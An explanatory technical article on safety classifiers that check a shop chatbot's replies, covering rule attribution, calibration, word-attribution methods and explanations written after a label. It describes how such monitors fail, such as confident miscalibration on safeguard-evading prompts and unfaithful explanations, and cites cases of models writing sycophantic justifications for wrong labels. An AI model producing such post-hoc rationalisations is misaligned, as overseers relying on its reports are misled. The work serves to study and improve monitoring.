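A message can also break several rules. Suppose the bot writes, "Your order is from March, but I'll refund it today, as I did for Anna Berg at 14 Mill Road." If the classifier names only rule 2, the bot will remove the promise and may leave the address in. A format with one code can even let such a message through. A classifier like YuFeng-XGuard might give 0.52 to rule 2, 0.45 to rule 3 and 0.03 to safe. It compares only the top code's probability with the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.8 the message passes, although 97% of the probability is on violations. The shop could avoid this by applying the threshold to the sum of the violation codes' probabilities.

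Listing every broken rule is difficult even for large models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides policies for 1,000 conversations, and each conversation breaks five or six rules on average. GPT-5.5, the best model overall of those tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its success rate fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Missing a single rule counted as failure, so the shop's task of finding one rule among three is much easier.

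Checking one rule at a time can help. In the cases with exceptions and conditions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found the exact set only 2.0% of the time when it read the whole policy. It reached 42.3% when it judged each rule separately, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out for it. The shop could run its classifier three times, once per rule, so that each label would carry its rule number. With a hundred rules, the hundred runs per message would be harder to justify.

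A classifier can label a case correctly but name the wrong rule. The largest AdaGuard model labelled 89.5% of 1,000 cases correctly and got the complete set of rules right in 77.1%. Half of those cases contained no violation, so there was no rule to name. The published rates imply that the model caught 411 of the 500 violations and named the complete set of rules for 287 of them, or 70%. On DynaBench, the same calculation gives 167 of 200, or about 84%. AdaGuard writes an analysis before its answer, so these figures don't show how well a classifier would do in direct-inference mode.

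A wrong rule number can be worse than none. If the bot receives the message for rule 3, it will look for a stranger's address, find none, and send the refund promise again. The shop's moderators should therefore record separately whether they agree with the label and whether they agree with the rule. Even a correct number doesn't establish that the classifier used that rule to choose the label, since *Verdict Without the Rule* found that general-purpose models reached correct verdicts in some other way.

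Two mistakes are easy to prevent. If someone reorders the policy, the software may fetch the wrong rule's message for "rule 2", so it should store the policy version with each label. A generative classifier might also return "rule 7" for a policy with three rules. The software should then send the case to a moderator instead of using a prepared message.

### What a score of 0.94 means

Adding the score to the template, as in "We are 94% sure that you broke rule 2," is justified only if the classifier's scores are calibrated and refer to that rule. Scores are calibrated when they match the frequency of correct answers, so that about 94 of every 100 messages with a score of 0.94 are violations.

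The shop can check this with messages that its moderators have reviewed. Suppose it takes 200 messages that the classifier flagged and groups them by score:

| Score | Messages | Average score | Confirmed violations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 26 (52%) | 0.08 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 33 (66%) | 0.14 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 81 (81%) | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each group:

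ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in group b, N is the total number of messages, accuracy_b is the share of the group that moderators confirmed and confidence_b is the group's average score. The shop's ECE is 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. When this classifier gives a message a score of 0.94, the message is a violation roughly 81% of the time. If moderators also agreed with the cited rule in only 63 of the 81 confirmed cases, "you broke rule 2" would be right about 63% of the time.

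An error of this size is realistic. When Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine classifiers on 12 datasets in 2024, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies. Several classifiers gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%. WildGuard was accurate but poorly calibrated on prompts written to get around safeguards, with an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for its own classifier, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. The researchers also showed several classifiers prompts a little at a time and found that a phrase such as "credit card details" could dominate the label, with very high confidence even when the context made the request harmless. A classifier that flags every refund promise could be just as confident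 when it flags one for last Tuesday's order.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a better result, an ECE of 4.3% for a classifier that returns only labels. A correction called temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. The method converts a score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back. A score of 0.94 has log-odds of 2.75, so with T = 1.9 the corrected score is 0.81. The operator chooses T from reviewed cases and should check it again when the policy, the model or the kind of message changes. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't fix a bad ranking. In the same paper, a classifier that reasoned first produced scores that were almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which left hardly any room to adjust a threshold.

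### When a template is enough

A template is enough when the rule is narrow, one remedy suits nearly every violation, and the reader can easily find the offending words. The shop's bot, for example, has its own one-sentence reply, it learns what to check from the message for rule 2, and the classifier will check its next attempt. If the rule number is occasionally wrong, the shop wastes a retry or two and can then send the case to a person.

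The seller needs more than a fixed message about rule 2, because European law requires the facts behind a removal and that message can't include the date of the order. Software can insert the date from the order record, but it can't identify from a rule number which words in a long post led to the label. A moderator reviewing a two-page conversation has the same problem, and would need the classifier to mark those words as well as name the rule.

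## Marking the words that led to the label

An operator can get an evidence span by calculating which words raised its existing classifier's score, or by training a classifier to output the words along with the label. The calculation gives better information about the classifier, but the trained output usually looks more sensible to a reader.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest calculation is leave-one-out deletion, which researchers also call occlusion. Software deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls:

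aᵢ = p(violation | x) − p(violation | x without word i)

Here x is the message and aᵢ is the importance of word i. A message of n words takes n + 1 runs, so the ten-word refund message takes 11.

The table shows invented results for two classifiers that both score the message 0.94. One applies the 60-day limit, and the other flags every promise of a refund.

| Word deleted | Applies the limit: new score | Drop | Flags every refund: new score | Drop |
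|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| order | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| is | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| from | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| March | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| but | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| I'll | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| refund | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| it | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| today | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The shop needs a cut-off for how large a drop must be before a word is marked. With a cut-off of 0.10, it would mark "March", "I'll" and "refund" for the classifier that applies the limit, but only "refund" for the one that flags every refund. A developer who saw that the date was unmarked would know that the fault may lie in the classifier rather than the bot.

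The drops are not shares of the score, and for the classifier that applies the limit they add up to 1.62. The violation needs both an old order and a promise, so deleting either one removes most of the score. Deleting one word at a time can also understate the importance of repeated words. If the bot writes "I'll refund it today, and the refund will arrive by Friday", deleting one "refund" leaves the other, so both may appear unimportant.

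Deletion also produces odd sentences, such as "Your order is from, but I'll refund it today." Few training examples look like that, so part of a drop may come from the broken grammar. Deleting whole phrases reduces this problem and saves time. The shop could test "from March" and "I'll refund it today" in three runs.

### Gradients and random samples

Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if the vector for a word changed slightly, without deleting any words. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier. A simple gradient can be misleading when the score is already close to 1, because small changes to any word's vector then make little difference to the score, even if the word was essential to the label.

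Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a blank version of the message and moving towards the real one in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the violation score, x holds the word vectors of the message, and b holds those of the blank version. The index i picks out one number in these vectors, and α goes from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full message). A word's importance is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. The importances of all the words add up to F(x) − F(b), so if the blank version scores 0.04, those in the refund message add up to 0.90. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

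LIME and SHAP delete many combinations of words. LIME removes words at random, scores each shortened message and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its word is still in the shortened message and 0 if it isn't, and the weight w is the word's importance. Shortened messages that resemble the original count for more in the fit.

SHAP gives each word a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This value is the average change in the score when the word is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose either of two mentions of "refund" is enough for a score of 0.94, and the score is 0.04 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each mention 0. SHAP gives each 0.45, because each is added before the other in half of the orders and raises the score by 0.90 in those orders.

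| Method | Runs for 10 words | Runs for 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 101 |
| Simple gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 32 steps | 32 forward, 32 backward | 32 forward, 32 backward |
| LIME, 1,500 samples | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| SHAP, every combination | 1,024 | about 10³⁰, so it has to sample |

If a small classifier takes 8 milliseconds per run, leave-one-out takes about 0.09 seconds for the refund message and LIME takes about 12 seconds. Both are faster if the classifier can process many versions at once. Gradient methods require access to the classifier's weights. The other methods need only its scores, so an operator can use them with a hosted moderation service.

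### Training a classifier to mark words

Asking an existing classifier to quote its evidence works badly. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 classifiers, most of them trained only to judge safety. YuFeng-XGuard's eight-billion-parameter model was the best at quoting evidence. Its labels had an F1 of 84% to 88%, but the evidence it quoted scored only 12% to 15% for overlap with the reference passages.

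Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, instead trained a classifier, LEG, to mark words from the start. It checks users' prompts. An encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector hᵢ that also reflects the surrounding text, and two heads use these vectors:

αᵢ = softmax(w · hᵢ + b), v = Σ αᵢhᵢ

label = softmax(Wₚv + bₚ)

mark for token i = softmax(Wₜhᵢ + bₜ)

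Softmax turns numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so the αs are weights and v is a weighted average of the token vectors. One head uses v to label the prompt safe or unsafe, and the other uses each hᵢ to decide whether to mark that token. The model has 86 million parameters and produces both outputs in a single pass, which takes 8.28 milliseconds on an H100, a fast data-centre chip. Neither head receives the other's output. They share an encoder, which makes it likely that they use similar information but doesn't guarantee it.

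Training the marking head requires examples with marked words, but existing datasets had only labels. Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini produce the marks by asking it both why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They kept the marks only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct label both times, even though one question assumed the wrong label. They then kept only the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", "hack" and "steal personal data" appeared in both answers, but "account" appeared in only one.

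This produced marks for 66% to 86% of the examples, depending on the dataset. The remaining examples trained only the label head. On one dataset, AEGIS2.0, fewer marks did nearly as well: marks for 20% of the examples gave an F1 of 73.9% for marked words, compared with 76.6% for all the available marks. An operator like the shop, which would have to annotate its own refund messages, might therefore start with a fraction of them.

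The training minimises the errors of both heads together:

L = (1 / 2σ₁²) · L(label) + (1 / 2σ₂²) · L(words) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

The model learns σ₁ and σ₂, which set the balance between the two tasks. Without the log terms, it could push the total error toward zero just by increasing both σs.

Within each task, the training also gives extra weight to difficult cases that fit a word's usual meaning. It multiplies the ordinary error by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer and γ controls how quickly the extra weight fades as p rises. For a word, δ measures how one-sided its use is in the training data:

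δ = |c(safe) − c(unsafe)| / (c(safe) + c(unsafe))

The c's count the word's safe and unsafe uses. If "refund" appeared in 90 unsafe contexts and 10 safe ones, δ would be 0.8. With p = 0.3 and γ = 2, missing an unsafe "refund" would then count 39% more than usual. For a safe "refund", δ is 0, so the error gets no extra weight. With the prompt-level version of δ, the extra weighting improved F1 in 22 of 36 comparisons, including 17 of the 24 on unfamiliar datasets.

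Learning to mark words had little effect on the labels of the largest LEG, which has 304 million parameters. Its F1 on AEGIS2.0 was 87.5%, compared with 87.4% for the same encoder trained only on labels. A smaller LEG did worse on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, scoring 68.7% against 76.6%. Islam and Surdeanu traced this to too many false alarms and raised the score to 75% by adjusting the threshold.

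Training on marked words might encourage a classifier to react to those words regardless of context. Islam and Surdeanu tested this with harmless prompts such as "how to kill a Python process?" After training on the WildGuardMix dataset, the largest LEG wrongly flagged 1.6% of them, compared with 6.4% for the label-only version. After training on AEGIS2.0, however, the 86-million-parameter LEG flagged 40.0%, slightly more than the 38.8% flagged by its label-only version. The training data evidently affected the rate of false flags far more than the marks did.

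### LEG compared with a reasoning model

ARBITER, a classifier of eight billion parameters, writes before it labels. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained it to give the best case that the prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. After that it outputs the label and, for unsafe prompts, a list of phrases copied from the prompt. It learned the phrases from LEG's annotations, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives the F1 for marked words, in per cent:

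| Trained on | Classifier | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | LEG, largest | 79.6 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ARBITER | 76.4 | 72.4 | 67.6 |
| WildGuardMix | LEG, largest | 76.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| WildGuardMix | ARBITER | 76.2 | 78.1 | 68.2 |
| ToxicChat | LEG, largest | 52.8 | 38.1 | 66.0 |
| ToxicChat | ARBITER | 65.0 | 62.7 | 66.7 |

LEG averages 73.8% and ARBITER 73.7% on test prompts from the dataset they were trained on. On the other datasets, LEG falls to 59.9% and ARBITER only to 68.7%.

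Islam and colleagues also trained the same eight-billion-parameter model to output the label and phrases immediately, without reasoning first. It averaged 66.1% on unfamiliar datasets, so the larger model accounts for about six points of ARBITER's nine-point advantage over LEG. Reasoning and a different way of weighting the training errors added the rest. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a version without reasoning and 45 times as long as the largest LEG. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced LR-GUARD, which outputs the same kind of phrases without first writing out its reasoning.

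A shop whose refund messages rarely change could use a small model like LEG. The larger direct-inference model looks safer for a shop that often adds products or changes its rules. Either model would need training on the shop's own policy, because both learned to detect unsafe prompts in general and don't identify which rule a prompt breaks.

### What a good span score means

F1 for marked words measures overlap with an annotator's marks. If M is the set of words the classifier marks and A is the annotator's set:

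precision = |M ∩ A| / |M|, recall = |M ∩ A| / |A|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a moderator marks "from March" and "I'll refund it today", six words in all. If the classifier marks "March", "I'll" and "refund", its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The same output would have an F1 of 0.80 if the moderator had marked only "March" and "refund".

F1 measures only whether the marks are plausible, because none of its terms depends on how the classifier reached its label. For the classifier that flags every refund, leave-one-out correctly marks only "refund" and scores 0.29 against the six-word annotation. A marking head trained on similar annotations might mark all six words and score a perfect 1, even though the date had no influence on the label. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test whether the marked words influenced the label. Comprehensiveness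 is how far the classifier's score falls when the marked words are deleted, and sufficiency is how well those words alone support the label.

This affects how to read LEG's advantage over LIME and SHAP. On AEGIS2.0, the largest LEG had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 45.9% for SHAP and 31.7% for LIME when both were applied to a label-only classifier of the same size. LIME and SHAP are meant to identify the words that influenced a classifier, but the F1 measures how well the identified words match those chosen by GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that methods applied after training are less effective. The gap may show that LIME and SHAP are poor at finding influential words, or that the classifier relied on words GPT-4o-mini wouldn't have picked.

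LEG's scores also fall when a person supplies the reference marks. One expert marked 50 prompts from each dataset, and the largest LEG scored 66.1% on AEGIS2.0, 58.4% on WildGuardMix and 50.4% on ToxicChat. Many of the disagreements between the expert and GPT-4o-mini were about where a phrase ends. GPT-4o-mini often marked "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

### When annotators disagree

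People also disagree about which words to mark, not just where a phrase ends. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two collections of social media posts in which several people labelled each post and marked the words that led to their label. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For the marked words, alpha was 0.49 among three annotators for the English posts and 0.62 between two experts for the Portuguese posts.

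Annotators may mark different words because they disagree about the label. In a post attacking immigrants and liberals, all three annotators marked "immigration" and "islamic". Two labeled the post hate speech. The third labeled it only offensive and also marked the insult "idiot", which the others had not. A majority vote on the words would discard "idiot" and with it the reason for the third annotator's label.

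Another option is to use the share of people who marked each word as its training target. If all three of the shop's moderators mark "refund" and one marks "today", the targets are 1 and 0.33. Muscato and colleagues found that such soft targets generally did better across their measures, but the results for marked words are mixed. With one training method, the best soft version raised F1 from 0.65 to 0.68 on the English posts but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.66 on the Portuguese ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gain could be due to chance.

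Combining the marks doesn't help much if the offence isn't in particular words. Five people rated the highlighted words in a post saying that girls should join the Boy Scouts so they can bring the boys sandwiches. Two gave the highlights 4 out of 5 for making sense, and the others gave 3, 2 and 1. The post is sexist because of what it implies, though its individual words are ordinary.

The shop should have two moderators mark the same messages, then calculate the F1 between their marks before judging a classifier's. If the moderators reach only 0.70, a classifier that reaches 0.68 has little room to improve.

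### When the reason is not in the message

Some replies break a rule by leaving something out. Suppose the shop adds a rule that every reply about refunds must mention the 60-day limit, and the bot writes, "I'll look into your refund." No word in this reply breaks the rule. Leave-one-out would probably mark "refund", because without it the rule no longer applies, and the bot might respond by avoiding the word. A better explanation would name the rule and state what is missing. The shop can also add a sentence about the limit to the reply and check whether the score falls.

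A violation can also depend on earlier messages. If the customer writes "I ordered it in March" and the bot answers "No problem, you'll get your money back today", the bot's reply doesn't contain the date, so marking words only in the flagged message would leave out part of the reason. To apply leave-one-out to the whole conversation, the software can first delete one message at a time, which takes 21 runs for 20 messages, and then test the words in the messages that mattered.

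In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a model called MTAG-Probe to find the user messages and phrases that made a chatbot's behaviour less safe. They established which ones mattered by replacing a message or phrase with neutral text, replaying the conversation and measuring how much safer the chatbot's behaviour became. MTAG-Probe reached an F1 of 63.6% for identifying the right messages, compared with 39.5% for a language model acting as a safety judge.

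The marked words also somewhat affected other classifiers' labels. Deleting MTAG-Probe's top choices, up to 15% of the user's words, changed 50.6% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" labels to "safe" on one set of conversations. Deleting random words changed 17.7%. For another classifier, ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7% and 15.2%. But MTAG-Probe marks only what users write, so in the refund conversation it could mark the customer's "March" but not the bot's promise.

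For public discussions, Wang and colleagues' CST display links risky messages to their threads so that moderators can see the context. Choosing messages from different groups of related messages recovered up to 3.3 percentage points more of the harmful ones than choosing them in order of risk, for the same amount of reading.

### When an identity term gets the weight

A span may mark a word that should not affect the score. Suppose a customer orders carpets for a mosque, the bot mentions the mosque in a reply about the refund, and deleting "mosque" lowers the score by 0.20. Rule 2 has nothing to do with religion, so the shop should replace "mosque" with "church" and run the classifier again. Under a rule against hate speech, it is less clear whether such a word should affect the score, because the group a post attacks is part of the evidence.

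Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether marks like this reveal bias. They took comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion, swapped in other groups, and measured how far the classifier's score moved:

unfairness = |f(original) − average f(versions with other groups)|

Here f is the probability of the label the classifier gave the original comment. They then checked whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave the identity term more weight in comments with greater unfairness.

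Several methods for marking words helped identify unfair predictions. Leave-one-out worked best for BERT, a small encoder, and methods based on the size of the gradient worked best for Qwen3-4B, a language model. Across 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions, unfairness averaged 5.02 points out of 100 in the half with the larger gradients on the identity term and 0.09 in the other half. Asking Qwen3-4B to list the five words behind its decision separated the cases less well. Unfairness averaged 3.55 points when it listed an identity term and 1.49 when it didn't.

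The weights were less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the groups in a sample of comments and measuring the unfairness directly. But penalising the classifier during training for giving weight to identity terms often narrowed the differences between groups in how often it missed toxic comments, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases.

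A marking head like LEG's could hide this kind of bias. Annotators explaining a refund violation would mark the date and the promise but not "mosque", so the head would learn to leave "mosque" unmarked even if that word had raised the score. An operator that shows trained marks to its moderators should also run leave-one-out on a sample of messages that mention religion, race or gender.

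## Writing a sentence of explanation after the label

Marked words show a moderator where to look, but not how those words break the rule. A generative classifier can explain that if it keeps writing after its label. For the refund message, it might continue, "The reply promises a refund on an order from March, which is more than 60 days old." An encoder can't do this because it can't generate text.

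### What happens after the label

The shop's software could get such an explanation in four steps:

1. The classifier receives the policy and the bot's reply and generates "violation, rule 2".
2. The software blocks the reply immediately.
3. If nobody wants an explanation, the software stops the classifier there.
4. If somebody does, the classifier continues from the same point. Its input now contains the policy, the reply and its own label.

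The fourth step can wait until someone disputes the label, even a week later, as long as the shop has kept the message, the policy, the label and the version of the classifier that produced it.

If x is the policy and the message, y the label and e the explanation, the probability of the whole output is

P(y, e | x) = P(y | x) · P(e | x, y)

The classifier chooses the label using only the first factor, which doesn't include the explanation e, so e cannot change the label. In reasoning mode, the label comes from P(y | x, r), which includes the trace r.

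The second factor takes the label as given, so if the label is wrong, the classifier still writes whatever text is likely to follow it, usually a justification. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o had to give a label, then categories, then an explanation. A user had asked where to buy a slave, and the assistant had suggested places to try. GPT-4o correctly labelled the exchange unsafe, but the first category it listed was child abuse, although neither the question nor the answer mentions children. The explanation then supported the category by stating that human trafficking often involves the exploitation of children.

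An explanation written after the label can still be true. Each token a generative classifier writes depends on the vectors it has already computed for the message, so the explanation could draw on the same information as the label. But it could equally well draw on other parts of the message, or on what people usually write about refunds.

The classifier's label may also differ from the one the system acts on. In an example from *YuFeng-XGuard*, the classifier gives a request the code for prohibited goods with a score of 0.67. The system blocks the request at a threshold of 0.5 but allows it at 0.8, where the classifier would still explain why the request is a violation. The software should therefore prompt the classifier for an explanation only when the two labels agree.

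### How three classifiers learned to explain

A classifier needs some training in what to write after its label, because without it the text that follows may be nonsense. In one output that Wen and colleagues reproduce, a classifier called Aegis Guard labels a conversation about body odour unsafe, adds a category code and then begins a news story about Indian politics.

In DynaGuard, the operator's software writes the first tag of the output. An opening "answer" tag makes the model give a label right away, while an opening "think" tag makes it write a reasoning trace first. After a fast label, the software can add an "explanation" tag, and the model then writes the explanation.

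It is less clear where DynaGuard learned to do this. Hoover and colleagues give one training objective for examples with only a label and another for examples with a trace before the label:

- Label only: minimise −log P(y | r, x)
- Trace, then label: minimise −log P(t, y | r, x)

Here r is the set of rules, x the conversation, t the trace and y the label. A third of the examples had traces, and a later stage of reinforcement learning also used a trace followed by a label. No objective covers a label followed by an explanation. An online summary of the conference version of Hoover and colleagues' paper describes the other two thirds of the examples as a label followed by a brief explanation, but the published formula for them covers only the label. The model card from the University of Maryland and Capital One names the base model, Qwen3-8B, and the datasets, which doesn't settle the order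 of the output. An operator who needs to know can check the target outputs in the published training code.

If DynaGuard did learn from such explanations, GPT-4o probably wrote them. When GPT-4o labelled the training conversations, it first discussed whether the bot had broken each rule and reached a decision. It then briefly explained its judgement, with quotations where possible, before recording the decision as a label. If DynaGuard didn't learn from these explanations, it relies on its training with traces and on what Qwen3-8B could already do. Either way, Hoover and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were faithful to DynaGuard. They read a sample and found it "human-coherent", which is a judgement of plausibility. The explanations did help another model correct some of its answers on IFEval, but a correct explanation could have done that without being faithful.

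YuFeng-XGuard's training definitely included explanations after the label. Its developers maximised

log P(y | x) + log P(e | x, y)

over 2.8 million examples. A large language model wrote a label and an explanation for each text, and a more capable one checked them for accuracy and coherence. Where the first model had assessed a prompt and a reply together, the developers split its reasoning into one explanation for each. They also dropped some of the examples in which the new label reversed the original dataset's label.

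YuFeng-XGuard receives only the names of its built-in categories, such as "Medicine", and has to learn their standards from the examples. Its explanation of a "Medicine" label can't quote a rule because the input doesn't contain one. When an operator adds a category, the input includes its definition, so the shop's explanation could quote the 60-day limit.

ThinkGuard is built on Llama Guard 3 and works in two rounds. It gives the label and any categories in the first round, then writes an explanation, which Wen and colleagues call a critique, in the second. Users who want only the label can stop after the first round. The training examples came from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and replies that people had already labelled, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote the critiques for them.

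The developers of YuFeng-XGuard and ThinkGuard measured how well their classifiers labelled text. Neither group measured whether the explanations were faithful.

### Explanations can still shape the labels in training

An explanation can't change the label it follows, but training a model to write explanations can change the labels it learns to give, because both tasks adjust the same weights. *YuFeng-XGuard* argues that its joint training objective guides the model towards labels it can coherently justify.

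ThinkGuard's results offer some evidence that training on explanations improves labels. Its average F1 on four test sets was 74.8%, compared with 72.3% for the same base model trained on labels alone. The gain came from ToxicChat, where F1 rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, and WildGuardMix, where it rose from 73.8% to 78.7%. ThinkGuard scored slightly lower than the label-only model on the other two sets. Better labels are a good reason to train on explanations, even for an operator who never displays the explanations, but they don't show that a particular explanation gives the reason for its label.

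Putting the label first doesn't seem to reduce accuracy either. With 15,000 training examples, Wen and colleagues got 81.2% of labels right on BeaverTails when the label came first and 78.1% when the explanation came first. The developers of YuFeng-XGuard compared the two orders on eight groups of tests, using a version trained on two million examples. Putting the label first scored higher on all eight, by 0.2 to 2.3 points of F1. They concluded that the model's explanations did not consistently support accurate judgements and might distract from them.

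After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels and categories, the explanation-first order did better in six of the eight groups. But this training barely improved label-first output, which the developers needed for speed, so they left it out of the final model. The explanations an operator gets from YuFeng-XGuard therefore come from the kind of training under which explaining first made the labels worse.

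### When the teacher already knows the answer

The models that wrote ThinkGuard's training critiques received the correct label first. This makes it easy to collect explanations that agree with their labels, but those models have to find reasons for a decision they didn't make, and the classifier learns to do the same.

One printed output from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B shows a search for reasons to fit a label. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the assistant describes two methods. The label is "unsafe" and the category is "violence, aiding and abetting, incitement", which is a single category in BeaverTails. The explanation begins with an attempt to work out why the conversation "is considered unsafe". It soon identifies fare evasion as a form of theft, then offers a reason for the word "violence": "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations".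 A simpler answer is that the assistant was helping someone break the law, which "aiding and abetting" covers. A classifier trained on many explanations like this one could learn to write about confrontations whenever it gives that label.

Language models will also write reasons for wrong labels. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) uses what it calls this "sycophantic tendency" to create training data for classifiers of hateful posts. The researchers gave a model a post and a label and asked it to explain, step by step, why the post should have that label, once with the correct label and once with each incorrect one. The explanations for incorrect labels became examples of what not to write. This method often improved the classifiers.

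In another part of the study, Nghiem and colleagues gave two models the correct labels for 384 posts and asked for explanations. In 42 cases, or 11%, the output contained a different label. An operator that collects explanations this way should at least discard any that give the wrong label.

A safer method is to hide the label from the teacher. The developers of YuFeng-XGuard did this for examples with custom rules. They first had a teacher model invent a rule that would either preserve or reverse a text's original label. If the teacher had also written the explanation in this step, it could have made something up to justify a badly written rule. So they gave the teacher the text and the new rule again, without its first answer, and used the new judgement and explanation. Another model then discarded the examples in which that judgement didn't follow from the rules.

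The shop could have a large model label old refund messages using the three rules and explain each label, then keep only the explanations whose labels match the moderators' decisions. This would remove explanations for some of the hardest cases, where good ones are most useful, so the shop might have moderators write those explanations by hand.

Hiding the label makes the training explanations more likely to be correct, but it doesn't make the classifier's explanations faithful, because they still imitate the teacher's reasons.

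### Asking a larger model to explain

The shop could send the message, the policy and the label to a larger language model and ask for the reason, instead of training its classifier to write one. This works with any classifier, including an encoder or a hosted service that returns only scores. The larger model will probably write better sentences, and the shop can give it the order record as well.

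But the larger model receives none of the classifier's internal state. Its explanation comes from

Q(e | x, y)

where Q is the larger model's probability. Nothing in this expression depends on how the classifier arrived at y. Take the shop's two imagined classifiers, one that applies the 60-day limit and one that flags every refund. Both label the refund message "violation, rule 2". The larger model receives exactly the same input in both cases, so it has the same chance of writing any given explanation. A developer can't use its explanations of this message to tell the two classifiers apart.

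When a classifier writes its own explanation after the label, it has access to the computation behind the label, though the explanation may not reflect that computation. The larger model lacks this access, but the shop can give it a little of that information by adding the results of leave-one-out deletion to its input. If those results are "deleting 'refund' lowers the score by 0.85; deleting 'March' lowers it by 0.01", the larger model could report that the label depended on the promise and hardly at all on the date.

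The larger model can also provide a second opinion. The shop can have it judge the message without showing it the classifier's label, then send the case to a moderator if the two labels differ. If they agree, the moderator's screen should present the explanation as the larger model's own reasons, such as "A second model also found a violation of rule 2, because the order is from March." This is more honest than "The classifier flagged this because the order is from March" and just as useful to someone deciding whether the label is right.

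### A format that software can check

Free text leaves room for mistakes that a stricter format would expose. One of YuFeng-XGuard's published examples includes a rule against describing a body part with more than three adjectives in a suggestive context. The message describes a woman's fingers as "delicate, slender, porcelain-white" and the curve of her collarbone as "smooth, elegant". The classifier labels it a violation with a score of 0.90. According to the explanation, the text describes the collarbone with four adjectives, but the explanation quotes five as if they appeared together, and three of those describe the fingers. If the rule means more than three adjectives for one body part, the message doesn't break it, and the label rests on a miscount.

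The shop could ask its classifier for three short fields after the label and add the fourth itself:

- Rule: one number from the policy.
- Quote: one or two phrases copied exactly from the message, each no longer than ten words.
- Reason: one sentence of no more than 25 words, connecting the quote to the rule.
- Remedy: the shop's prepared text for that rule, which the software inserts.

The software can also stop the classifier after 80 tokens, so that a runaway explanation costs little. A good output for the refund message would be:

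> Rule: 2
> Quote: "from March"; "I'll refund it today"
> Reason: The reply promises a refund on an order from March, which is more than 60 days old.
> Remedy: Check the date in the order record. If the order is past the limit, remove the promise and explain the limit.

A classifier with no such restrictions might write:

> Rule: 2
> Quote: "I guarantee you a full refund"
> Reason: The assistant promises a refund, which could mislead the customer, expose the company to legal liability and damage trust in the brand.
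> Remedy: The assistant could offer store credit instead.

The second output names the right rule but doesn't help the bot. It quotes words the bot never wrote. Its reason leaves out both the date and the 60-day limit, so it would fit any promise of a refund. The shop also may not offer store credit.

A few lines of code can catch several of these faults:

- The rule number must exist in the stored version of the policy and match any number in the label.
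- Each quote must appear word for word in the message, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks. In a conversation, it must come from the speaker whose message the classifier flagged.
- Any number or date in the reason must appear in the message, the rule or the order record.
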